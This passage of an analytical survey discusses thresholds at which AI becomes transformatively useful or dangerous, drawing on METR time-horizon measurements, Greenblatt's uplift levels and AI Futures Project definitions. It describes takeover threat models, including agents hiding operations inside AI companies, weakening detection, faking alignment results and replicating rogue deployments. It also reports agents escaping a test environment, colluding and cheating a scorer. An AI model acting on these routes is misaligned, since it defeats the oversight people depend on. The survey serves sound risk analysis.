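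In August 2026 Cotra described how AI could seize power without first replacing human labour. AI agents would set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and draw in newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of how it developed AI. If governments and militaries came to depend on that AI, it could seize power through them. Cotra expected that within six months the leading agents would be able to set up such an operation. Cotton-Barratt thought a similar hidden AI would struggle, so the risk depends largely on how well companies monitor their own systems.

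### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI becomes dangerous at a particular level of ability. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in AI as Normal Technology, they define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. An AI that can write a difficult program has a capability, but whether it can also order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions depends on what people let it do. They argue that catastrophe would therefore require people to give AI too much power, and that people could choose not to, however capable it became.

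They expect business incentives, backed by regulation where necessary, to discourage companies from using AI without enough oversight. In their guide, they add that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

One objection is that people may give AI this power anyway. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to cautious uses such as predicting criminal risk, where simple statistical tools remain the norm. The AI Futures Project replies that 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. It also points to $800 million in contracts between the US Defense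 Department and four AI companies. This is good evidence that people adopt AI quickly, but weaker evidence that they give up control, because a doctor who asks for advice still makes the decision.

AI may also gain power that nobody meant to give it. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts over a million AI models. Hugging Face said the attack involved "tens of thousands of automated actions", as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had managed to communicate. Some 700 of them worked together on the attack. Most were trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they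 could cheat on a test.

Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, denies that the real lesson of the incident is that AI went rogue, and warns that self-serving hype is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The agents were not trying to take over the world, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that OpenAI had designed the test environment badly. But more capable AIs need better-designed environments. The incident also makes it more plausible that separate AIs would cooperate, as Karnofsky assumes, although these agents shared a much narrower aim than overthrowing humanity.

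In a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team that people should not give AI enough power to cause a catastrophe if it turns out to be misaligned. They also agree that AI would not be a normal technology if, within the next decade, companies developed and deployed systems that could do virtually everything the best humans can do. But the *AI 2027* team expects control without alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. In its view, limiting AI's power can raise the danger threshold but can't remove it.

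### One AI, different verdicts

The arguments lead to different conclusions about an AI that matches a good human worker at any computer task and runs as 300 million copies throughout the economy, while people still operate the mines, power plants and chip factories. Karnofsky would consider it dangerous if the copies could coordinate. Cotton-Barratt would expect a modest investment in safety to be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about superintelligence, so it doesn't settle whether this AI is dangerous. By Cotra's test, the AI couldn't kill everyone and survive, although it might still take over and make people work for it. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the danger would depend on what people allowed the copies to do.

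These verdicts differ partly because the writers have different catastrophes in mind and assume different precautions. The verdicts could therefore change even if the AI's intelligence stayed the same. If robots took over the mines, power plants and factories, the AI would no longer need people to survive. If its developer cut spending on safety, Cotton-Barratt might consider the AI dangerous after all. Preventing the copies from communicating would weaken Karnofsky's case, but the Hugging Face attack suggests that this may be hard.

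## Transformatively useful AI and top-expert-dominating AI as a pair of definitions

Comparing AI with human workers is one way to put both thresholds on a single scale. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, and his colleagues introduced the term "transformatively useful AI" for AI that can speed up crucial research or other decisive work by a large factor without surpassing experts at everything. Greenblatt later described a higher level, top-human-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project adopted this level in its forecasts under the name TED-AI.

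If transformatively useful AI marks the useful threshold and top-expert-dominating AI marks the danger threshold, the range between them covers AI that does a great deal of research but is still worse than the best people at something important. The danger threshold is the more doubtful of the two, because Greenblatt presented expert dominance as the point at which human cognitive labour becomes obsolete, and AI could become dangerous earlier or later than that.

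### How much help is transformative

"Transformatively useful AI" differs from the older term "transformative AI". Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, explains the older term as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and adds that most people misunderstood this. A brilliant AI that nobody used would therefore not be transformative, but it could still be transformatively useful, because that term concerns what the AI is able to do.

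"A large factor" can't be applied without a number, and Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024) offers a scale. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run three times faster, and a "10x AI" is as useful as having them run ten times faster. Greenblatt calls this labour acceleration, which is a form of uplift. He assumes that the company spends as much on running the AI as on salaries and has had about six months to fit the AI into its work. The baseline is employees with only the AI that was public in January 2023.

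He also estimates how much each level would speed up overall AI progress. He assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from software research and that AI speeds up only this part. If the uplift is Y and a shortage of computing power removes a share t of the gain, the acceleration is 2/5 × [(Y − 1)(1 − t) + 1] + 3/5. With Y = 3 and t = 0.25, this is 1.6. For a 10x AI he guesses 3.2, which implies a t of about 0.39. This t is higher because he expects computing power to limit research more as labour becomes plentiful. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, about twice the earlier pace, falls between these two values, but the comparison is rough because METR's baseline period already included some help from AI.

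Greenblatt's essay doesn't specify whether a threefold or tenfold uplift counts as transformatively useful. Tenfold fits the term better, though a threefold uplift would already let a safety team do three years' work in one if experiments didn't slow it down. Both levels are well below expert dominance. He described a 3x AI as roughly as smart as a weak junior engineer, but much faster and more knowledgeable, and a 10x AI as roughly as smart as the median engineer at a leading AI company. These descriptions now look too modest in some fields. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent work by AI that includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, which no junior engineer could write.

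A commenter on Greenblatt's essay argued that even fairly weak AI could count as 2x or more, because companies already use AI to produce and grade the data that newer models learn from. Employees working at double speed without that AI might not have managed to build the newer models at all. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do. The commenter answered that an AI could then score below 2x and still set off very rapid progress, if it was mediocre at human tasks but extremely good at mass-producing training environments. Any scale built on human work has this weakness, although the commenter thought such a case unlikely in the short term.

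### Two versions of expert dominance

In Greenblatt's original definition, the AI must strictly dominate top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely. It must be at least twice as fast and cost no more than five times as much. If an expert would take ten hours on a task and charge $2,000, the AI must finish within five hours and cost no more than $10,000. The experts may use only AI from before 2023, because otherwise an expert could hand the whole task to the AI and tie with it.

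An earlier, much stricter cost condition required the AI to cost half as much as the expert. Greenblatt dropped it when he saw that outperforming experts could itself cause an AI to fail the condition, because experts' wages would fall and the price of computing power would rise until employers hardly cared which they used.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires only that the AI be at least as good as top experts, with no separate condition on speed. Its working test is whether the AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of current remote jobs in the United States. The AI need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power. If the computing power needed grew in proportion to the number of jobs, doing the full 95% would take almost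 five times as much as the country has. An AI could therefore pass the test years before it was able to replace the workforce.

The test for TED-AI is also easier to meet than the definition in one respect, because most remote jobs don't need a top expert. An AI could automate 95% of them and still be worse than the best scientists at science. Unlike the project's test for superintelligence, the TED-AI test doesn't set a standard of quality for the work.

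Small differences like these can change a forecast substantially. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median estimate. The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is looser, so the problem is worse. After the head of the chip company Nvidia declared in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived, Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*, noted that the term has no universally accepted definition. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, use AGI to mean TED-AI, and had brought forward their median dates for it by about a year and a half.

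### A fast engineer with poor judgement

An AI might do most research engineering but choose experiments poorly. Suppose AI researchers spend 80% of their time writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and the AI makes this part ten times faster. They spend the other 20% deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean, and the AI doesn't help with that. The uplift is then 1/(0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6.

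This AI is past Greenblatt's 3x level, so it meets the first definition if a threefold gain is large enough. It could not reach 10x by getting faster at engineering, because even instant engineering would leave the other 20% and limit the uplift to 5x. It is not TED-AI, because choosing experiments is a cognitive task and top experts are better at it. It might still pass the 95% test, because AI researchers hold very few of the country's remote jobs, but its poor judgement would probably show up in other jobs too, such as management.

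The AI Futures Project separates these abilities in its model. An automated coder can replace a company's whole coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher must also match the best human researcher in what the project calls research taste (skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them). Even that doesn't amount to expert dominance. Greenblatt later wished he had included full automation of AI research as a separate level. He said it would probably fall below TED-AI, which would also need to have no other weaknesses relative to people, such as in vision.

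The AI in the example may not stay weak at choosing experiments for long. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, checked his own settings and found that, under the model's assumptions, an AI that speeds up coding about tenfold also has the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company. If this is roughly right, an AI that is transformatively useful because of its engineering will soon have passable judgement too, and will have covered much of the range between the two definitions.

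### Danger before expert dominance

An AI that is good at engineering but has poor research judgement could still do serious damage. It would write most of the company's code, perhaps including the code that monitors it, and it could sabotage security or safety research.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (2025) gives Greenblatt's guesses about the risk at a company that makes no particular effort against hidden misalignment. The risk from 3x AIs would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure is about 5% for 10x AIs and 25% for AIs just able to automate AI research fully. He says the risk rises steeply because more capable AIs are more likely to be seriously misaligned, people give them more to do with less supervision, and they are better at gaining power.

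All three levels probably come before TED-AI, so on these guesses expert dominance is much too late a danger marker for a careless company. If a straight line on logarithmic axes joins the first two guesses, someone who would accept at most a 1% risk would have to stop at an uplift of about 5. Greenblatt stresses that the numbers are very uncertain. They also combine the chance that an AI is seriously misaligned with the chance that it succeeds in doing harm. If a 10x AI had a 20% chance of being seriously misaligned, a 5% overall risk would mean a 25% risk from a misaligned one. Carlsmith's condition does not depend on the AI's motives, so by that standard a 10x AI would already be past the danger threshold.

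In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt described how an AI takeover might happen. Some routes need AI far beyond any expert, such as inventing nanotechnology against its developer's wishes. Others might work with AIs that were "merely fast at human level" and very well coordinated. These AIs could escape, build their own industrial base and release biological weapons, or wait until countries had built robot armies and then seize them. He thought the most plausible route was for the AIs to fake the results of alignment experiments and do useful work until people had handed them everything.

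Apart from the nanotechnology, these plans need skill at hacking, biology, deception or organisation, but not at virtually everything. An AI with the necessary skills would be just as dangerous if it wrote poor novels. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* makes the related point that no human has expert-level ability across the board, though a large group of top experts would if they could be combined. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to using human breadth as a yardstick for AI because they doubt that people are truly general either. Abilities in use in 2026 support the concern about narrow skills. Genewein and colleagues' list also includes AI that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of which could give a user powers they shouldn't have.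 The AI drafted repairs, but attackers need the same skill at finding flaws.

Cotra's point about self-sufficiency casts doubt on whether narrow skills are immediately enough, but it is a weak reason to wait for expert dominance, because companies and governments could give AI control of robots and military systems before then.

### Countermeasures above expert level

Expert dominance could also be too early a marker, if precautions still work when AI reaches it. In the same interview, Greenblatt said it was very plausible that a developer could keep control of misaligned AI while AI research was first being automated, if that process were slowed somewhat. With clever strategies, some worked out by the AIs themselves, control might last until AI was somewhat above the human range. He was pretty sceptical that control could hold against vast numbers of superhuman AIs all working against their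 developer.

This is compatible with his 25% guess, which leaves out such precautions. Together, the two suggest the danger threshold could fall well below TED-AI at one company and a little above it at another. Greenblatt would like developers to pause for an extended period around the point where AI can run an AI company by itself, so that people can study the systems and use them for a lot of safety work. He bases the timing of the pause on what people could still do with the AI, and accepts that it might come somewhat before or a bit after full automation.

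The number of AIs matters here as well as precautions. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, an AI that only just met Greenblatt's cost condition, at five times the price of an expert, would cost the same as the expert after 14 months and about 1/200 as much after five years. Karnofsky's argument from sheer numbers would then apply much more strongly, even though the AI's abilities had not changed. Greenblatt expects the price of computing power to rise sharply once AI labour is valuable, which could slow the fall in cost.

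### Google DeepMind's percentiles

In the earlier *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared AI with people in finer steps, ranking it by the share of skilled adults it could match. Level 2, "Competent", begins at the 50th percentile, Level 3 at the 90th and Level 4 at the 99th, while Level 5 AI outperforms everyone. They rated narrow and general AI separately, so a chess program could be at Level 5 for its one task while the chatbots of 2023 had reached only Level 1 as general systems. They also rated autonomy on a separate scale, because they thought risk depends on both an AI's ability and how freely people let it act.

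TED-AI would fall near the boundary between Levels 4 and 5. The useful threshold could be far lower. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, argues that "Competent" AI would probably be enough to transform society. If so, the range between the two thresholds would include nearly the whole upper half of human ability, unless AI also becomes dangerous at a low level of ability.

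DeepMind used the scale again to set the scope of its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan covers AI up to Level 4, meaning systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work. Level 4 is a lower threshold than TED-AI, which has to outperform top experts, not just the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and on virtually all tasks rather than a wide range.

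Shah and colleagues plan for severe harm from AI within the limit, through both misuse and misalignment, so the limit is not an estimate of the danger threshold. They also see no fundamental obstacle to AI going beyond human ability. They stop at Level 4 because they expect capabilities to grow without large jumps as computing power and research effort increase. A developer can then prepare for the next few steps, test the precautions and revise them before going further. However, they think it plausible that automated research could leave very little time between steps.

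Many systems working together could also exceed a limit placed on each system's ability. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that merely automating human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could achieve things qualitatively beyond what people do. Genewein and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, later examined the AI that the safety plan had left out, and describe superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. By that standard, a developer could keep every model at Level 4 and still end up with a superintelligence made of many copies.

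## Task tests: how long a task marks each threshold

METR measures the length of software task an AI can finish. This is narrower than testing whether an AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything, which would require tests of virtually every skill. Several people have used task lengths to say when AI could automate research or escape human control. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But the proposed lengths for fairly similar abilities range from a week to three years.

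### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, and that other fields showed similar trends but different horizons.

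The AI then attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six separate runs on each task, or about a thousand in all. Each task has clear success criteria that a program can check. METR also looks for runs in which the AI cheated and counts them as failures.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is

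p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which p(t) = 0.8, which works out as h / 4^(1/b).

Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The AI then has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task, a 50% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. If b were 2, the 80% horizon would be two hours instead of one, and the chance of success on a 16-hour task would be about 6%.

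A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to that model's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the AI again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

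The human times also come from people new to the work. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less.

### From two hours to a working week

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes that November. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, as Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

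METR published new results in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

This is much faster than the original trend, in which horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimated about 3.5 months from METR's revised data in early 2026. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and could not keep doing so for long. The November figure shows no sign of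 that slowdown yet.

Cotra also expected slower progress. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative. The November result of a working week, or about 40 hours, is near the top of her January range.

### Why the tests ran out

The horizon estimates have become less precise as they have risen. To find a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the AI usually completes and some that it usually fails. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Once an AI completes nearly all of them, METR has few failures to use in estimating the task length at which the AI's success rate falls to 50%.

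In November 2025 METR checked how much room its tests had left to measure stronger AIs by combining the best result any AI had achieved on each task, as if a single AI had done them all. That imaginary AI had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes when METR left out tasks that seemed faulty. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near this limit, small choices in the analysis change the estimated horizon. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of older models changed less, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Cotra says the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than those for short tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

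Estimates for Mythos Preview differ widely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put its 50% horizon at 87 hours by extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, which METR can measure better than the 50% horizon because it has more tasks of about that length. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon was about 5.4 times its 80% horizon. The same ratio would put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at about 17 hours. A horizon of 87 hours would require a ratio of 28, so that estimate is probably much too high.

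The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so an estimate of 20 hours might really be anywhere from 9 to 46 hours. This error matters more for thresholds than for trends, because a threshold is a particular task length.

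Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always make it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of length, but the longest tasks have the least data.

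New results from Kinniment and colleagues partly address the shortage. METR added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### METR's two precursors to takeover

METR has used time horizons to argue that particular models were not yet dangerous. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 concluded that more capable models would very probably be safe too, if they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on OpenAI's earlier model o3. METR later saw that this argument was circular, because it limited the risk by assuming a limit on capability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also describes how another AI reviewed GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. The review suggested that this was unlikely, and also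 found many cases of cheating.

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead asked what OpenAI might build within six months. It looked for two abilities that it considers precursors to an AI takeover:

- AI R&D automation, in which AI makes researchers more than ten times faster than they would be without any AI, or otherwise sets off an extremely rapid rise in capabilities.
- Rogue replication, in which AI can acquire the resources it needs to run independently of people, keep them, and avoid shutdown.

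The first is a form of uplift and matches Greenblatt's 10x AI. An AI with that ability would be past the useful threshold on most accounts, and at a careless company it might also be past the danger threshold. The second is more directly related to danger, because people can't simply switch off an AI that has its own servers and income.

METR estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had grown, using many resampled versions of its data. It projected each estimate forward to April 2026, assuming that OpenAI could have had an equally capable model 60 days before releasing this one. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper limit.

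It then argued that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either precursor. An AI at that level would fail at least half the time on longer projects, such as rebuilding an old video game just by playing it, or building a system that runs AI models and keeps working when hardware fails. The AI's 80% horizon would be only about five hours.

For a tenfold speed-up, people would also have to stop checking most of the AI's work. If reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes a share c of the time needed to write it by hand, the speed-up can't exceed 1/c, even if the AI writes the code instantly. METR thinks c is above 10% in at least some areas. If c were 20%, for example, the limit would be fivefold.

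METR argues that rogue replication would require an AI to do far more complex things, reliably, while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. AI agents at the time did much worse in such conditions than on software tests. Some could complete difficult coding tasks that take people an hour, yet made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a METR study from early 2025, AI gave experienced programmers little or no increase in speed, although horizons were already about an hour.

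The conclusion would have held even with large measurement errors. Counting successful cheating as success and removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR also gave the model, including an early version of it, five attempts at each of two projects that would take a person more than 20 hours, and all ten attempts failed. A curve through the model's 50% and 80% horizons implies about a 16% chance of success on a 20-hour task, so ten failures are unsurprising.

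The argument is weaker in its step from 20 hours to safety. METR had versions of only three of its five example projects of that length, relied on statements from OpenAI that it could not verify, and did not say what length would be enough. The 20-hour figure is therefore a lower limit on where the precursors begin, and the true lengths could be 30 hours or 3,000.

METR also left out sabotage inside AI companies, which it had considered for GPT-5, because it found the problem's boundaries hard to define. An AI that faked safety research could contribute to a takeover without replicating itself or speeding up research tenfold. Greenblatt considered that kind of deception the most plausible route to takeover, so the report isn't a full estimate of the danger threshold.

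### What happened after the projection

Mythos Preview appears to have passed METR's projected 13 hours 25 minutes in March 2026, a month before the projection's date. The projection did not strictly fail, because it covered only OpenAI and Mythos Preview is Anthropic's model. The lower end of Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 hours, was also still within the projection. But anyone who had treated the projection as a worst case for the whole industry would have been wrong, or very nearly wrong, in less than five months. By November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about twice METR's 20-hour limit.

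METR's claim that 20 hours is too short for a tenfold speed-up has held up better. In November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI accounts for an acceleration of about 1.7 times. Under the formula Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, and with no extra computing power, this corresponds to an uplift of about 2.6 times. A tenfold uplift would give an acceleration of about 3.5 times, which is above the top of METR's range. So AI with horizons of around a working week does not seem to have made researchers close to ten times faster.

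Rogue replication is harder to judge. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable models inside four AI companies early that year. METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or protect one from a determined effort to shut it down. This fits METR's earlier view that horizons of up to 20 hours were not enough for an AI to survive against opposition.

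The same study found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating adversaries, the skills a rogue AI would need most. The length of software tasks an AI can complete is therefore a better measure of its usefulness to programmers than of its ability to escape. An AI could complete software tasks of almost any length and still be unable to replicate, or it could become good at hiding before it could handle much longer software tasks.

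### A week, six months or a year

Greenblatt has suggested that AI could nearly automate the job of a research engineer once it can do tasks that take about a week. GPT-6 Astra has roughly reached that length on METR's tests, but OpenAI's research intern needed human help with most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed. If Greenblatt meant a week as measured by METR's tasks, that estimate now looks too short.

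*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* guessed that AI would need a time horizon of about six months to double the pace of research inside AI companies. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the company reached about that pace with horizons much closer to a week. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, so the guess was perhaps 25 times too high. Anthropic's unreleased models may have longer horizons than the models METR has measured, but probably not 25 times longer.

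Kokotajlo uses a more demanding standard, the AI Futures Model's automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. He originally required an 80% horizon of three years but later cut this to one year. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that change alone brings the automated coder's predicted arrival forward by nearly six months. With the original doubling time of seven months, it would bring the arrival forward by about eleven months.

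A one-year 80% horizon is also much more demanding than a one-year 50% horizon. METR expects the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so Kokotajlo's one-year 80% horizon corresponds to a 50% horizon of about four years, or 8,000 working hours. That is 200 times a 40-hour working week. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI will go from a one-week to a four-year 50% horizon in a little over two years. At seven months per doubling, it would take about four and a half years.

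Some of this difference comes from the jobs. An AI can nearly automate an engineer's job while people still handle the cases it gets wrong, but a company that has dismissed its engineers has nobody left to handle them. The required success rate also depends on how easily people can spot a failure and how much damage it does. A 50% success rate may be good enough for a data analysis that a colleague will check, but it would be far too low for code that controls access to a company's servers.

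Horizons quickly become very short as the required success rate rises. The curve through the two readings for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would put its 99% horizon at about 36 seconds, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes at 50%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks and the results would be very sensitive to faulty ones. So nobody has good measurements at the reliability levels that matter most for leaving AI unsupervised.

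### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, they don't depend on earlier conversations or knowledge of a particular company, and a program can usually score the result. When METR had people judge the whole result instead, AI did substantially worse.

The open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 results also show this. In one, AI designed new tests of AI capabilities, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them clearly useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, AI rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

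The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) by comparing extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best AI available on 1 September 2026, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would therefore be about 12 minutes on real work.

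Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap. The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on an index of other tests, not from METR's own measurements. A 50% horizon of a working week suggests an 80% horizon nearer 10 hours, which would make the gap about fiftyfold. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, whereas people have completed most of METR's. Still, errors of this kind would have to be very large to close the gap.

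A gap of that size could explain much of the disagreement between Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. If an AI's METR horizon must be 33 times as long as the real tasks it can do, then week-long real tasks require a METR horizon of about 1,300 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work. This is close to the year Kokotajlo requires, although he uses an 80% success rate. The two might be picturing similar AIs if Greenblatt meant real work and Kokotajlo meant METR's tests. But the ratio between the two measures isn't fixed. Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026 because AI improved more slowly on OpenAI's real work than the extrapolations implied.

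### Whether any length is enough

An AI with a one-week horizon might be able to do a year's work if someone can divide the work into week-long pieces. METR counts something as one long task only if people can't easily split it up. By this rule, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. It is an open question how much of a year's research is a single long task. Greenblatt's one-week threshold is easier to defend if little of it is.

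Suppose a year's project consists of 50 week-long tasks, and the AI has a 50% chance of completing a task on each attempt. If someone can recognise every failure and have the AI try again, the project takes about 100 attempts. With no checks, the chance that all 50 tasks succeed on the first attempt is less than one in a thousand trillion. Even at 99% reliability per task, the chance is about 61%.

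Real projects would fall somewhere between these cases. GPT-5's results suggest that an AI may fail some tasks no matter how often it tries, so people would have to do those themselves or find another way to divide the work. Checking the work is also hardest in the fields where people most want help. An AI with a one-week horizon could probably manage a year of rewriting old software, which people can test piece by piece, long before a year of conceptual alignment research.

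An AI with a finite horizon may also never fully replace people. On METR's curve, the chance of success always falls towards zero as tasks get longer. An AI that handled long projects as well as people do would keep succeeding at tasks of any length that people can complete, so its curve would never cross 50% and its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon. For AI to replace people, either horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially, as they do in the *AI 2027* scenario, or companies must find that some finite horizon is enough in practice.

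The task length at which a company could dismiss its programmers may depend as much on what they know as on how long their projects last. METR's timings come from people new to the code, while a company's engineers may have spent years learning why it works as it does. If AI can pick up that knowledge quickly from documents and old code, a horizon of a few months might be enough. Otherwise, even an AI with a one-year horizon would be like a very capable contractor on the first day, who doesn't yet know the code.

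## Observation inside AI companies: how much AI already speeds up research

METR's task tests compare AI with people who are new to a piece of work. Inside an AI company, AI helps people who already know the code, and the company can see whether its models improve faster as a result. Outsiders used to depend almost entirely on what the companies chose to publish about this. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, which provided the best evidence outsiders have had so far of how near AI is to the useful threshold for AI research.

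### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

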